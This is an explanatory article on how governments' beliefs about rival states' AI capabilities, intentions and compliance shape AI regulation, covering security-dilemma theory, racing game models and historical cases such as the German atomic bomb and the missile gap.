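# How Beliefs About Rival States Shape AI Regulation: Racing and International Coordination

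## How a belief about a rival becomes a choice about rules

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws, standards and official practices by which governments control how companies and public bodies build and use AI. Much of it resembles the regulation of other products, in which a government weighs the harm a rule would prevent against the burden it would impose. Several states want to lead in AI, and some regard each other as rivals. When a government writes rules for the most capable systems, it therefore also has to ask whether a safety rule at home would protect the public or give an advantage to a rival that adopts none. Facts about the domestic industry cannot settle this, so the government has to form a view of another state, often on thin evidence, and its rules then depend on that view. Most of the writing on the subject concerns the United States and China.

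The stakes depend on which kind of AI a government has in mind. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed test yet, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term for AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability, though since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general. A rival with slightly better frontier models may win customers and some military advantage, while a rival with superintelligence might, on some accounts, be able to take over the world. A short lead could grow into a very large one through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and the improved systems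 speed it up further. Whether this will happen is disputed, but a government that expects it has much more reason to fear coming second.

### Three beliefs about a rival

Talk of a foreign "threat" in AI usually combines three beliefs that a government could hold separately. The first is about the rival's capability (what models, chips and researchers it has, and how far ahead or behind it is). The second is about its intentions (what it wants and will do with AI, especially whether it is racing). The third is about its compliance (whether it would keep to ethical or legal limits, including those it has accepted).

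AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and existing measurements of it are imprecise and often wrong. Intentions are even harder to judge. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose work underlies most of this debate, thought that they may be impossible to establish even after the event and with all the records open. States can also judge one better than the other. In the historical cases that Jervis reviews in *War and Misperception* (1988), the European powers seem to have read each other's intentions better than each other's capabilities before 1914, but worse before the Second World War. Jervis adds that when a rival does something unwelcome, officials tend to conclude that they misread its motives, though they may instead have misread the situation it faced. The same applies to regulation, where a state that loosens its AI rules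 might be seeking dominance or might be worried about a weak economy.

Compliance is a separate matter, since even a friendly government may be unable to make a lasting promise. Jervis (1978) stresses in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, because minds change, new people take office and new opportunities arise. Conversely, a determined competitor may still respect particular limits. Several states have given assurances about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, and ranking each country's best AI models would not resolve that doubt. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

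In practice, it is easy to confuse a rival's capability with its intentions or its willingness to keep an agreement. A strong new Chinese model is evidence of Chinese capability, but it is weak evidence that Beijing wants to dominate others with AI, and almost no evidence that Beijing would break an agreement.

### The security dilemma and two models of conflict

Even two states that want only to be safe can frighten each other. With no world government to protect them, states take defensive measures that make others less secure, and the others respond with similar measures. This is called the security dilemma. Jervis observes that Britain before 1914 needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that a navy of that size was bound to menace any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended. The problem gets worse when a government assumes the other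 side knows its measures are defensive, because it will then treat any objection to them as a sign of aggression.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the same process in US-China relations. Xiao argues that the language of a race leads policymakers to read even precautionary measures as strategic moves. A malfunctioning AI system could also look like a deliberate attack.

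Could a government simply watch what its rival does and infer the motive? Rarely, according to Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, since the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Two models of conflict fill the gap, and they lead to opposite policies. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's work, sets out the steps:

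- In the spiral model, one state applies threats or punishment and expects better behaviour. The other, frightened or angry, becomes more aggressive. The first concludes that it was too mild and adds more pressure, until a minor difference has become a major confrontation. The remedy is conciliation.
- In the deterrence model, one state makes concessions and expects better behaviour. The other sees weakness and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the other does not believe it and goes too far. The remedy is to be unyielding from the start.

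Applied to AI, the spiral model supports regulating at home, explaining the rules and avoiding steps that alarm the rival. The deterrence model supports protecting a lead and distrusting one-sided restraint. Jervis thinks the two camps disagree less about theory than about what the other state wants. Pressuring a rival that is mainly afraid is a mistake, as is making concessions to one that wants to expand. The handout lists further questions, including whether the rival sees itself as an aggressor, how strong it is, and whether a concession would increase its power to demand the next one. The last question matters a good deal for AI, because a rival that gained the lead through a concession might use it to get further ahead.

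Jervis thinks states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it, partly because threats are more noticeable than cooperation. During the Korean War, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson was confident that China would not feel threatened by American troops advancing towards its border. When China intervened, American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility.

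However, the bias alone is not enough to judge a particular case. British governments in the 1930s had learned that fear feeds fear, and they mistakenly applied that lesson to Hitler. In the same decade, escalating threats between the United States and Japan mostly revealed an existing conflict of aims. A spiral can also occur without any misunderstanding. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* identifies a kind in which a state knows that its security measures threaten others and takes them anyway. Better information about motives would not be enough to stop that kind. Jervis advised combining firmness with reassurance, so that a policy would not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival proved wrong. He admitted that nobody had fully worked out how to do this.

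### A worked example

A small game shows how a state's belief about a rival can determine its choice about rules. Suppose two states each choose to regulate AI or to race. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each state, with the home state's payoff first.

| | Rival regulates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home state regulates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Home state races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

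Let p be the home government's estimate of the probability that the rival will regulate. Regulating then has an expected payoff of 4p + 0(1 − p), or 4p. Racing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Regulating is the better choice only if 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3. At p = 0.5, the expected payoff is 2 from regulating and 2.5 from racing, so the government races, although both sides would be better off if both regulated. At p = 0.8, the payoffs are 3.2 and 2.8, so it regulates.

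This is an assurance game, which the literature also calls a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both sides regulate and one where both race. These are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. A government may lower p because it thinks the rival wants to race, or because it thinks the rival would sign a rule and then ignore it.

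Beliefs about a rival's capability affect the choice mainly by changing the payoffs. Suppose the home state has a comfortable lead, so that regulating alone would leave it with 1 instead of 0. The threshold then falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis recounts a similar argument among American officials over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. The two groups could have disagreed about the programme even if they had agreed entirely about Soviet intentions.

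If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the rest of the first table stays the same, racing has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Regulating, with an expected payoff of 4p, would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain that its rival will regulate does better by racing (5 against 4). This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, trust can't make regulating the better choice, and believing a rival's sincere promise to regulate raises the expected payoff from racing. The prospects for regulation are better if the same players expect to meet repeatedly, because each can make its future restraint depend on the other's.

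Much therefore depends on whether winning alone is worth more than shared restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes that it is not. After accounting for the risks of a race, it ranks mutual restraint first, racing alone second, a mutual race third and one-sided restraint last, which is the order in the first table. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, arguing that superintelligence is dangerous to the state that builds it. Someone who expects the winner to keep control of the technology and gain lasting dominance will assign a higher payoff to racing alone, and may see the same situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

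If a mutual race were the worst outcome, say −1 for each side, and racing alone were still worth 5, the game would become a game of chicken. Regulating would then be better only when p is *below* 1/2. A government that expected its rival to race would have a reason to hold back, so each side would have a reason to look as reckless as possible.

Governments do not always consider every combination of their own and a rival's choices. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. As Jervis notes, it compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but omitted the option of neither building. It concluded in favour of building the railway.

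In an assurance game, anything that raises p can change the choice. Verification raises p by letting each side check the other. Dividing a large bargain into small steps also raises p, since it limits what either side can lose by being cheated once. Neither method protects a state if its rival later changes its mind. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a dispute over how far reassurance can work at all. "Offensive realists" think states must assume the worst about each other, while other scholars think a peaceful state can always find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be believed but is not too risky to send. Real rules also vary in strictness, and the formal models of technology races allow for this by letting each side choose a level of safety.

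### Two kinds of regulatory race

A "regulatory race" can go in either direction. In a downward race, jurisdictions loosen their rules, or decline to write any, to attract companies or speed them up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind this, that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. If every state believes this, each one that loosens its rules gives the others a reason to do the same. In an upward race, jurisdictions hurry to regulate first, because a company that wants to sell in a large market has to meet its rules and may find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. A state that expects others to regulate then has a reason to move sooner, so that the others adapt to its rules. A state can take part in both races at once, for example by loosening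 its rules for developers while promoting its technical standards abroad.

### The case for racing and the case for coordination

Advocates of racing argue that if the first state to build AGI or superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, a country that comes second could lose its ability to govern itself, and fewer accidents at home would not make up for that. They expect a rival that means to race to continue even if others stop, so one-sided restraint would change who leads without making the technology safer. They also worry that an authoritarian state could use its lead for surveillance, propaganda and military pressure. Vice President JD Vance raised this danger at the Paris AI summit in 2025, where he also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and American officials and companies have often used the same argument against domestic AI laws. Advocates put little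 trust in promises, because software is easy to hide and leaders cannot bind their successors. They argue that a state that is ahead can deter its rivals, negotiate from strength and use some of its lead to work on safety. And if an intelligence explosion is possible, a state that delays by a few months might never catch up.

Advocates of coordination answer that a race endangers even the country that expects to win it. Rendall and colleagues warn that the rival may come first after all, that the race may start a war, and that humanity may lose control of systems more intelligent than itself, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built them. A lead may also be too short to justify the risk. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that well-designed rules can help innovation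 by reducing uncertainty. On this view, rivals can coordinate out of self-interest, since each wants to avoid a disaster, and an agreement that holds back both also reduces the chance that the other will gain a decisive advantage. They can start with small steps, such as the technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises, shared terminology and channel for communicating about AI incidents that Xiao proposes. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American sprint might provoke it to start.

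## What formal models of a technology race predict

The games in the last section let each state either regulate or race. In practice, a government can also choose something in between, such as one month of safety tests instead of six. Formal models of technology races allow for this by letting each competitor decide how much safety to give up for speed. These models are useful for working out which beliefs about a rival would make a race more dangerous. Their percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has yet finished a race to AGI and there is little data to test the models against.

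### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of this work builds on a short technical report from Oxford University. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The rules are simple:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
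- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The letter e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A government's enmity therefore depends on what it thinks its rival intends. It is high if the government expects the rival to use AI to dominate other countries, and low if it expects the rival to trade and share the benefits.

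Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The follower compares two payoffs. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. If it cuts corners and overtakes, its own AI works with a probability just under s − D. It will therefore stay behind if

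s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors reach the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from staying behind and at most 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from overtaking, so it has nothing to gain by being less careful. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would overtake it.

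Lower enmity reduces the risk even if neither side's technology changes, and so does a larger lead. With enmity (e) at 0.4, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 lets the leader choose complete safety. This is the formal basis for the argument for staying ahead, since a country with a comfortable lead can take precautions that could make it lose a close race.

The effects of a larger lead and greater enmity can work against each other. Suppose a government holds its rival back, which increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.75. The leader's safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The result also depends on the *follower's* enmity, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader on safety. A leader can therefore take more safety precautions if it makes its rival less afraid of losing.

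### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that openness between AI rivals often increases the danger, even though secrecy might seem to be part of what makes rivals dangerous. In their full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table below uses their formulas to calculate the risk of disaster in three examples, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

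| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or full knowledge, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. Under private knowledge, teams know only their own capabilities. The weak ones take the most risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. Under full knowledge, teams know each other's capabilities as well, and the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. As µ rises, both a close runner-up and a field of weak teams become less likely, but the chance of a close runner-up falls more slowly, so full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge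 when µ is high. When enmity and µ are both lower, as in the last row, full knowledge can be safer.

Adding teams to a race usually raises the risk. It can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest merging teams, building trust and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

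These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome. Its model has two states and a quantity called decisiveness, m, which measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

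Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because states have less reason to give up safety for an advantage that luck may cancel. The effect of openness also depends on luck. With high enmity (0.9) and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, mainly because a state that knows it is far behind may stop competing. Disclosure might therefore reduce the danger early in a race, when nobody is sure which methods will work, and increase it near the end.

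A government's beliefs about the technology can therefore be as dangerous as its beliefs about its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to take needless risks. They also suggest a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its *rival* believes the race is decisive.

Enmity (e) in the model can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would greatly shift the balance of power. A state would not take reckless risks over a slightly better fighter jet, even against a bitter enemy. Reassurance about a rival's motives can therefore lower e only to a limited extent if a government thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first will control everyone else.

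In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but real competitors also run risky tests during the race. If the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, both states take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. The model also predicts that a democracy will be less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. This prediction depends on autocracies minding a disaster less, an assumption that Emery-Xu and his co-authors base on research about war casualties. It is unclear whether the assumption holds for AI accidents.

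### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft they marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found circumstances in which a larger lead increases the risk, which never happens in the 2013 formula. In each of their model's many periods, two states decide whether to wait, deploy a weaker but fairly well understood version of a technology, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. The knowledge gained by waiting makes any given version safer, but waiting also gives the rival a chance to go first.

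A state that is far behind has little chance of winning and tends to wait. Two evenly matched states may both choose a weaker but safer version of the technology. The most dangerous competitor is one that is behind but still capable, and that would hate to lose. It can compete only by deploying technology it does not understand well, and the leader may then rush too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. In these circumstances, the risk falls if the laggard catches up. Under some further conditions, whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous depends on enmity multiplied by how well the less advanced technology works. A gap is more dangerous when this product is high, and a tie is more dangerous when it is in a middle range. When it is low enough, nobody deploys early.

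Holding a hostile and capable rival a short distance behind could be worse than letting it catch up or getting much further ahead, which weakens the argument that any lead is better than none. Stafford and colleagues caution against turning this into a general rule, and think it may be better to reduce enmity directly. In their model, as in the others, more enmity never lowers the risk. *The IAEA Solution*, a related paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a possible bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides would keep to the bargain out of self-interest.

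Safety research can also backfire. In one example, enmity is set at 0.3 and the states' choices depend on the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys its most powerful version of the technology. If that chance is above about 20 per cent, neither side deploys until the laggard catches up, and then both choose the weaker version. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, only the laggard holds back while it is behind. Below about 17 per cent, both sides always deploy the most powerful version they have. An improvement that lowers the chance from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore makes a disaster *more* likely over the whole race. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers speed up because they have better brakes. The summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the problem to races in which the competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies.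 If they are, making those technologies safer reduces the risk of disaster.

### When regulation helps and when it is needless

None of these models asks whether a government should step in. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, do, using evolutionary game theory, in which competitors copy whatever seems to be working for others instead of calculating the best move. Each competitor develops AI either safely or unsafely. An unsafe one moves v times as fast but loses everything with probability p. (Han and his co-authors write the speed as s, which here already stands for safety.)

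Suppose the prize is so large and near that income from products along the way hardly matters. Two competitors split the prize equally if they are both safe or both unsafe. If both are unsafe, they reach it v times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both therefore gain more per unit of time when both are safe if 1 > v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/v.

What they will actually do is another matter. A safe competitor gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe competitor gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, again v times sooner and with probability 1 − p. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, safety pays better only when 1/2 > (3/2)v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v). This condition also determines which behaviour is more likely to spread by imitation. If unsafe development is one and a half times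 as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent, and they mark out three zones:

- Below 33 per cent is the "innovation zone". Competitors take risks and are better off for it, so regulation would reduce their gains.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent is the "dilemma zone". Competitors would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation helps here.
- Above 78 per cent is the "compliance zone". The danger to themselves is enough to make competitors careful, so regulation is needless.

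As the number of competitors grows, the dilemma zone expands and the compliance zone disappears. If the prize is far away, steady income matters more than finishing first, and safe behaviour spreads on its own. Strict monitoring may in that case hold back useful risk-taking. A government's view of how soon a rival could win therefore affects whether it should regulate and in which direction.

The thresholds favor risk-taking far too much if applied directly to frontier AI. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the competitors' average payoff, which leaves out harm to everyone outside the race. Including that harm would shrink the innovation zone and widen the range in which regulation helps.

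Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Paired participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

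The two researchers preregistered their main predictions, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The 2019 thresholds for a short race would put 60 per cent in the dilemma zone and 90 per cent in the compliance zone, so one might expect players to behave clearly differently at the two levels, although the two games are not identical.

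In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if that move had been unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among pairs who had both just played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han also kept the competition the same throughout, so the experiment cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking. The results do fit the idea that people respond more to a rival's visible behaviour than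 to the danger itself, though it is less certain that governments do the same.

### Races without a finish line, and disasters worse than defeat

Restraint has better prospects in two models from 2026. In the first, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the race has no finish line. Two companies choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily at a slower rate. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader holds back. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, much as in an assurance game.

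Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two companies' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both developed AI at full speed, and that safety research advances at half that speed. If the risk of disaster is constant once AI gets ahead of safety, keeping pace with safety is better for the companies than racing for ever only if that risk is at least (1 − 0.5) × 10 per cent, or 5 per cent a year. The model counts only lost profits, so companies that also cared about the harm to society would hold back at a lower level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

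Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, ignorance was safest because each team chose only once, and knowing that a rival was close could only tempt it to cut corners. When rivals meet repeatedly, information also lets each one check that the other is holding back. Openness is therefore more valuable to states that are trying to keep an agreement than to states that are simply racing.

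Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, return to two states and let each either pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Unlike the 2013 model, theirs allows a catastrophe to cost more than victory is worth. Four situations can result:

- Both states pause, because catastrophe would cost too much.
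- Both race, because each fears a rival's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each has to trust the other.
- The leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive, consistent with the finding that decisive races are more dangerous. Roussel and his co-authors stress that states act on how harmful they *believe* losing control would be. The paper cites expert statements, government actions and opinion polls as signs that this perceived harm is growing, but polls are only indirect evidence of what governments believe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

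### How far the assumptions hold

Most of the models have a single winner. In AI the prize might be smaller and easier to share, since a company or country that comes second can still sell products and copy methods. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. If first place brings no lasting dominance, e should be low, and most of the danger in the 2013 model disappears. The people most convinced that the winner will take everything therefore have the strongest reasons to race, and also the strongest reasons to worry about the danger of racing.

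A state can contain several competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AGI race between two identical players, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part. This matters for the argument about leads because safety in the 2013 model depends on the gap between the top two *teams*, wherever they are. If both are American, the United States could be far ahead of China while neither company could slow down for safety without risking being overtaken by the other, unless the government restrained them or they agreed to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more pieces shifts its resources towards speed.

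The models also assume that competitors know the payoffs, including how much the other side minds losing. Under the formula s = D/e, misjudging this in either direction can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the follower's true enmity is 0.4, so the leader could choose s = 0.5 without being overtaken. If the leader wrongly believes the follower's enmity is 1, it chooses s = 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent instead of 50. If the leader instead believes enmity is 0.4 when it is really 0.5, it chooses s = 0.5, and the follower expects a payoff of only 0.25 from staying behind and almost 0.3 from overtaking. The follower therefore reduces its own safety and wins, with a risk of disaster just over 70 per cent. The leader must also believe that AI is dangerous, because a government that thinks its AI can't cause a disaster has no reason to give up any of its lead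 for safety.

Finally, each unit of safety in the 2013 model reduces a developer's speed by one unit. Some precautions slow developers down, but others may make a system more reliable and therefore more useful. Stafford and colleagues accept that the design that gives a state the greatest advantage may sometimes also be the safest in some respects. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, a leader with D = 0.2 and e = 1 could choose s = 0.4 instead of 0.2, as if its lead had doubled. Making safety less of a drag on speed would achieve this without holding the rival back, and so without giving it a new reason for enmity.

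## Three earlier races and what was really known about the rival

In the models, a leader that misjudges its rival can make a disaster more likely. Nobody can yet say how badly governments are misjudging each other over AI, since most of the evidence is secret. But for three older contests, the archives are open enough to compare what officials believed with what was true. The Allies built the atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one, and the United States expanded its missile forces while many Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead. Both rivals were much weaker than feared. In the third contest, the United States underestimated its rival. It gave up its biological weapons and signed a treaty banning them, while the Soviet Union signed the same treaty and secretly expanded its own programme.

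In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl use the atomic bomb and missile races to warn against panic about Chinese AI. They do not discuss biological weapons, a case that supports a different warning.

### The German bomb

The Allies had good reason to worry. Experiments by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany in December 1938 led to the discovery of nuclear fission, as The New York Review of Books recounts. The physicists who first raised the alarm, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in the United States and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, were refugees from Europe who knew how good German science was.

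On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein traces what the Allies knew about the German work at each stage. Fear among American scientists peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States moved from research to production. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs on America in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German work, but he reasoned that the Germans probably knew what the Americans knew and would act on it. The warning also helped his case for speeding up his own project.

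Compton correctly judged what the Germans knew but not how they would use it. Belfield and Ruhl date Germany's decision against a crash programme to the same month. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany continued with a modest reactor project.

Evidence of this reached the Allies slowly:

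- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily account for the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of industrial production.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. He refused to treat this as final while some reports, such as those about German stocks of raw material, remained unexplained.
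- In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
- In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured documents, interviews, laboratories and river water that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have had doubts until the spring of 1945.

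Groves's caution made some sense. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a hundred times as bad as continuing the project, even a 1 per cent chance of it would have been reason enough to continue. The problem is that this reasoning holds up against almost any evidence. Wellerstein notes that Groves found the uncertainty convenient, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

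By then the project also had other purposes. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's scientific adviser, had told the president in June 1943 that the emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind as the target. Yet according to CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Few people there asked whether to stop, and many had begun to fear a nuclear arms race after the war. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, according to his own account, which is reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

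Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. They argue that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons and freed resources worth 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. It would also have left the Soviet Union with no American secrets to steal, so its bomb would have taken longer. It is hard to say how much longer, because the physics was known in several countries.

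The Germans misjudged their rival too. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how German nuclear scientists in Allied custody believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima. Germany had assumed that nobody else was likely to succeed. The case shows that a government can also underestimate a real race.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), an internal history since released by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reports that agency analysts accepted this claim as fact in a June 1959 paper.

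A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met in August 1959, it learned of only 15. The panel concluded that Moscow was proceeding deliberately, without a crash programme, but it still expected a Soviet force of several hundred missiles.

US intelligence had not found any operational launch sites, so its analysts estimated the size of the Soviet missile force from guesses about Soviet intentions. The main forecast, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, explains that they worked out how many missiles Soviet planners would need for various purposes and then judged which purpose the Soviets had in mind. Having 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 would have given Moscow a good chance of crippling American bomber bases. That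 would have required a crash programme, which the analysts did not see, so they settled on 140 to 200. Air Force intelligence believed the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and forecast 640 by mid-1963, against 350 to 450 in the main estimate.

In August 1960 the agencies issued a new estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, in which they admitted that they still could not identify an operational launch site away from the test range. The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were treating the lack of evidence as a gap in their knowledge rather than as a reason to lower the forecast. CIA analysts calculated that a large missile force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force replied that the searchers were looking in the wrong places. Its critics could not disprove this because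 much of the Soviet Union had not yet been photographed.

Satellites settled the matter. According to CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they thought ICBMs were most likely to be, and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers.

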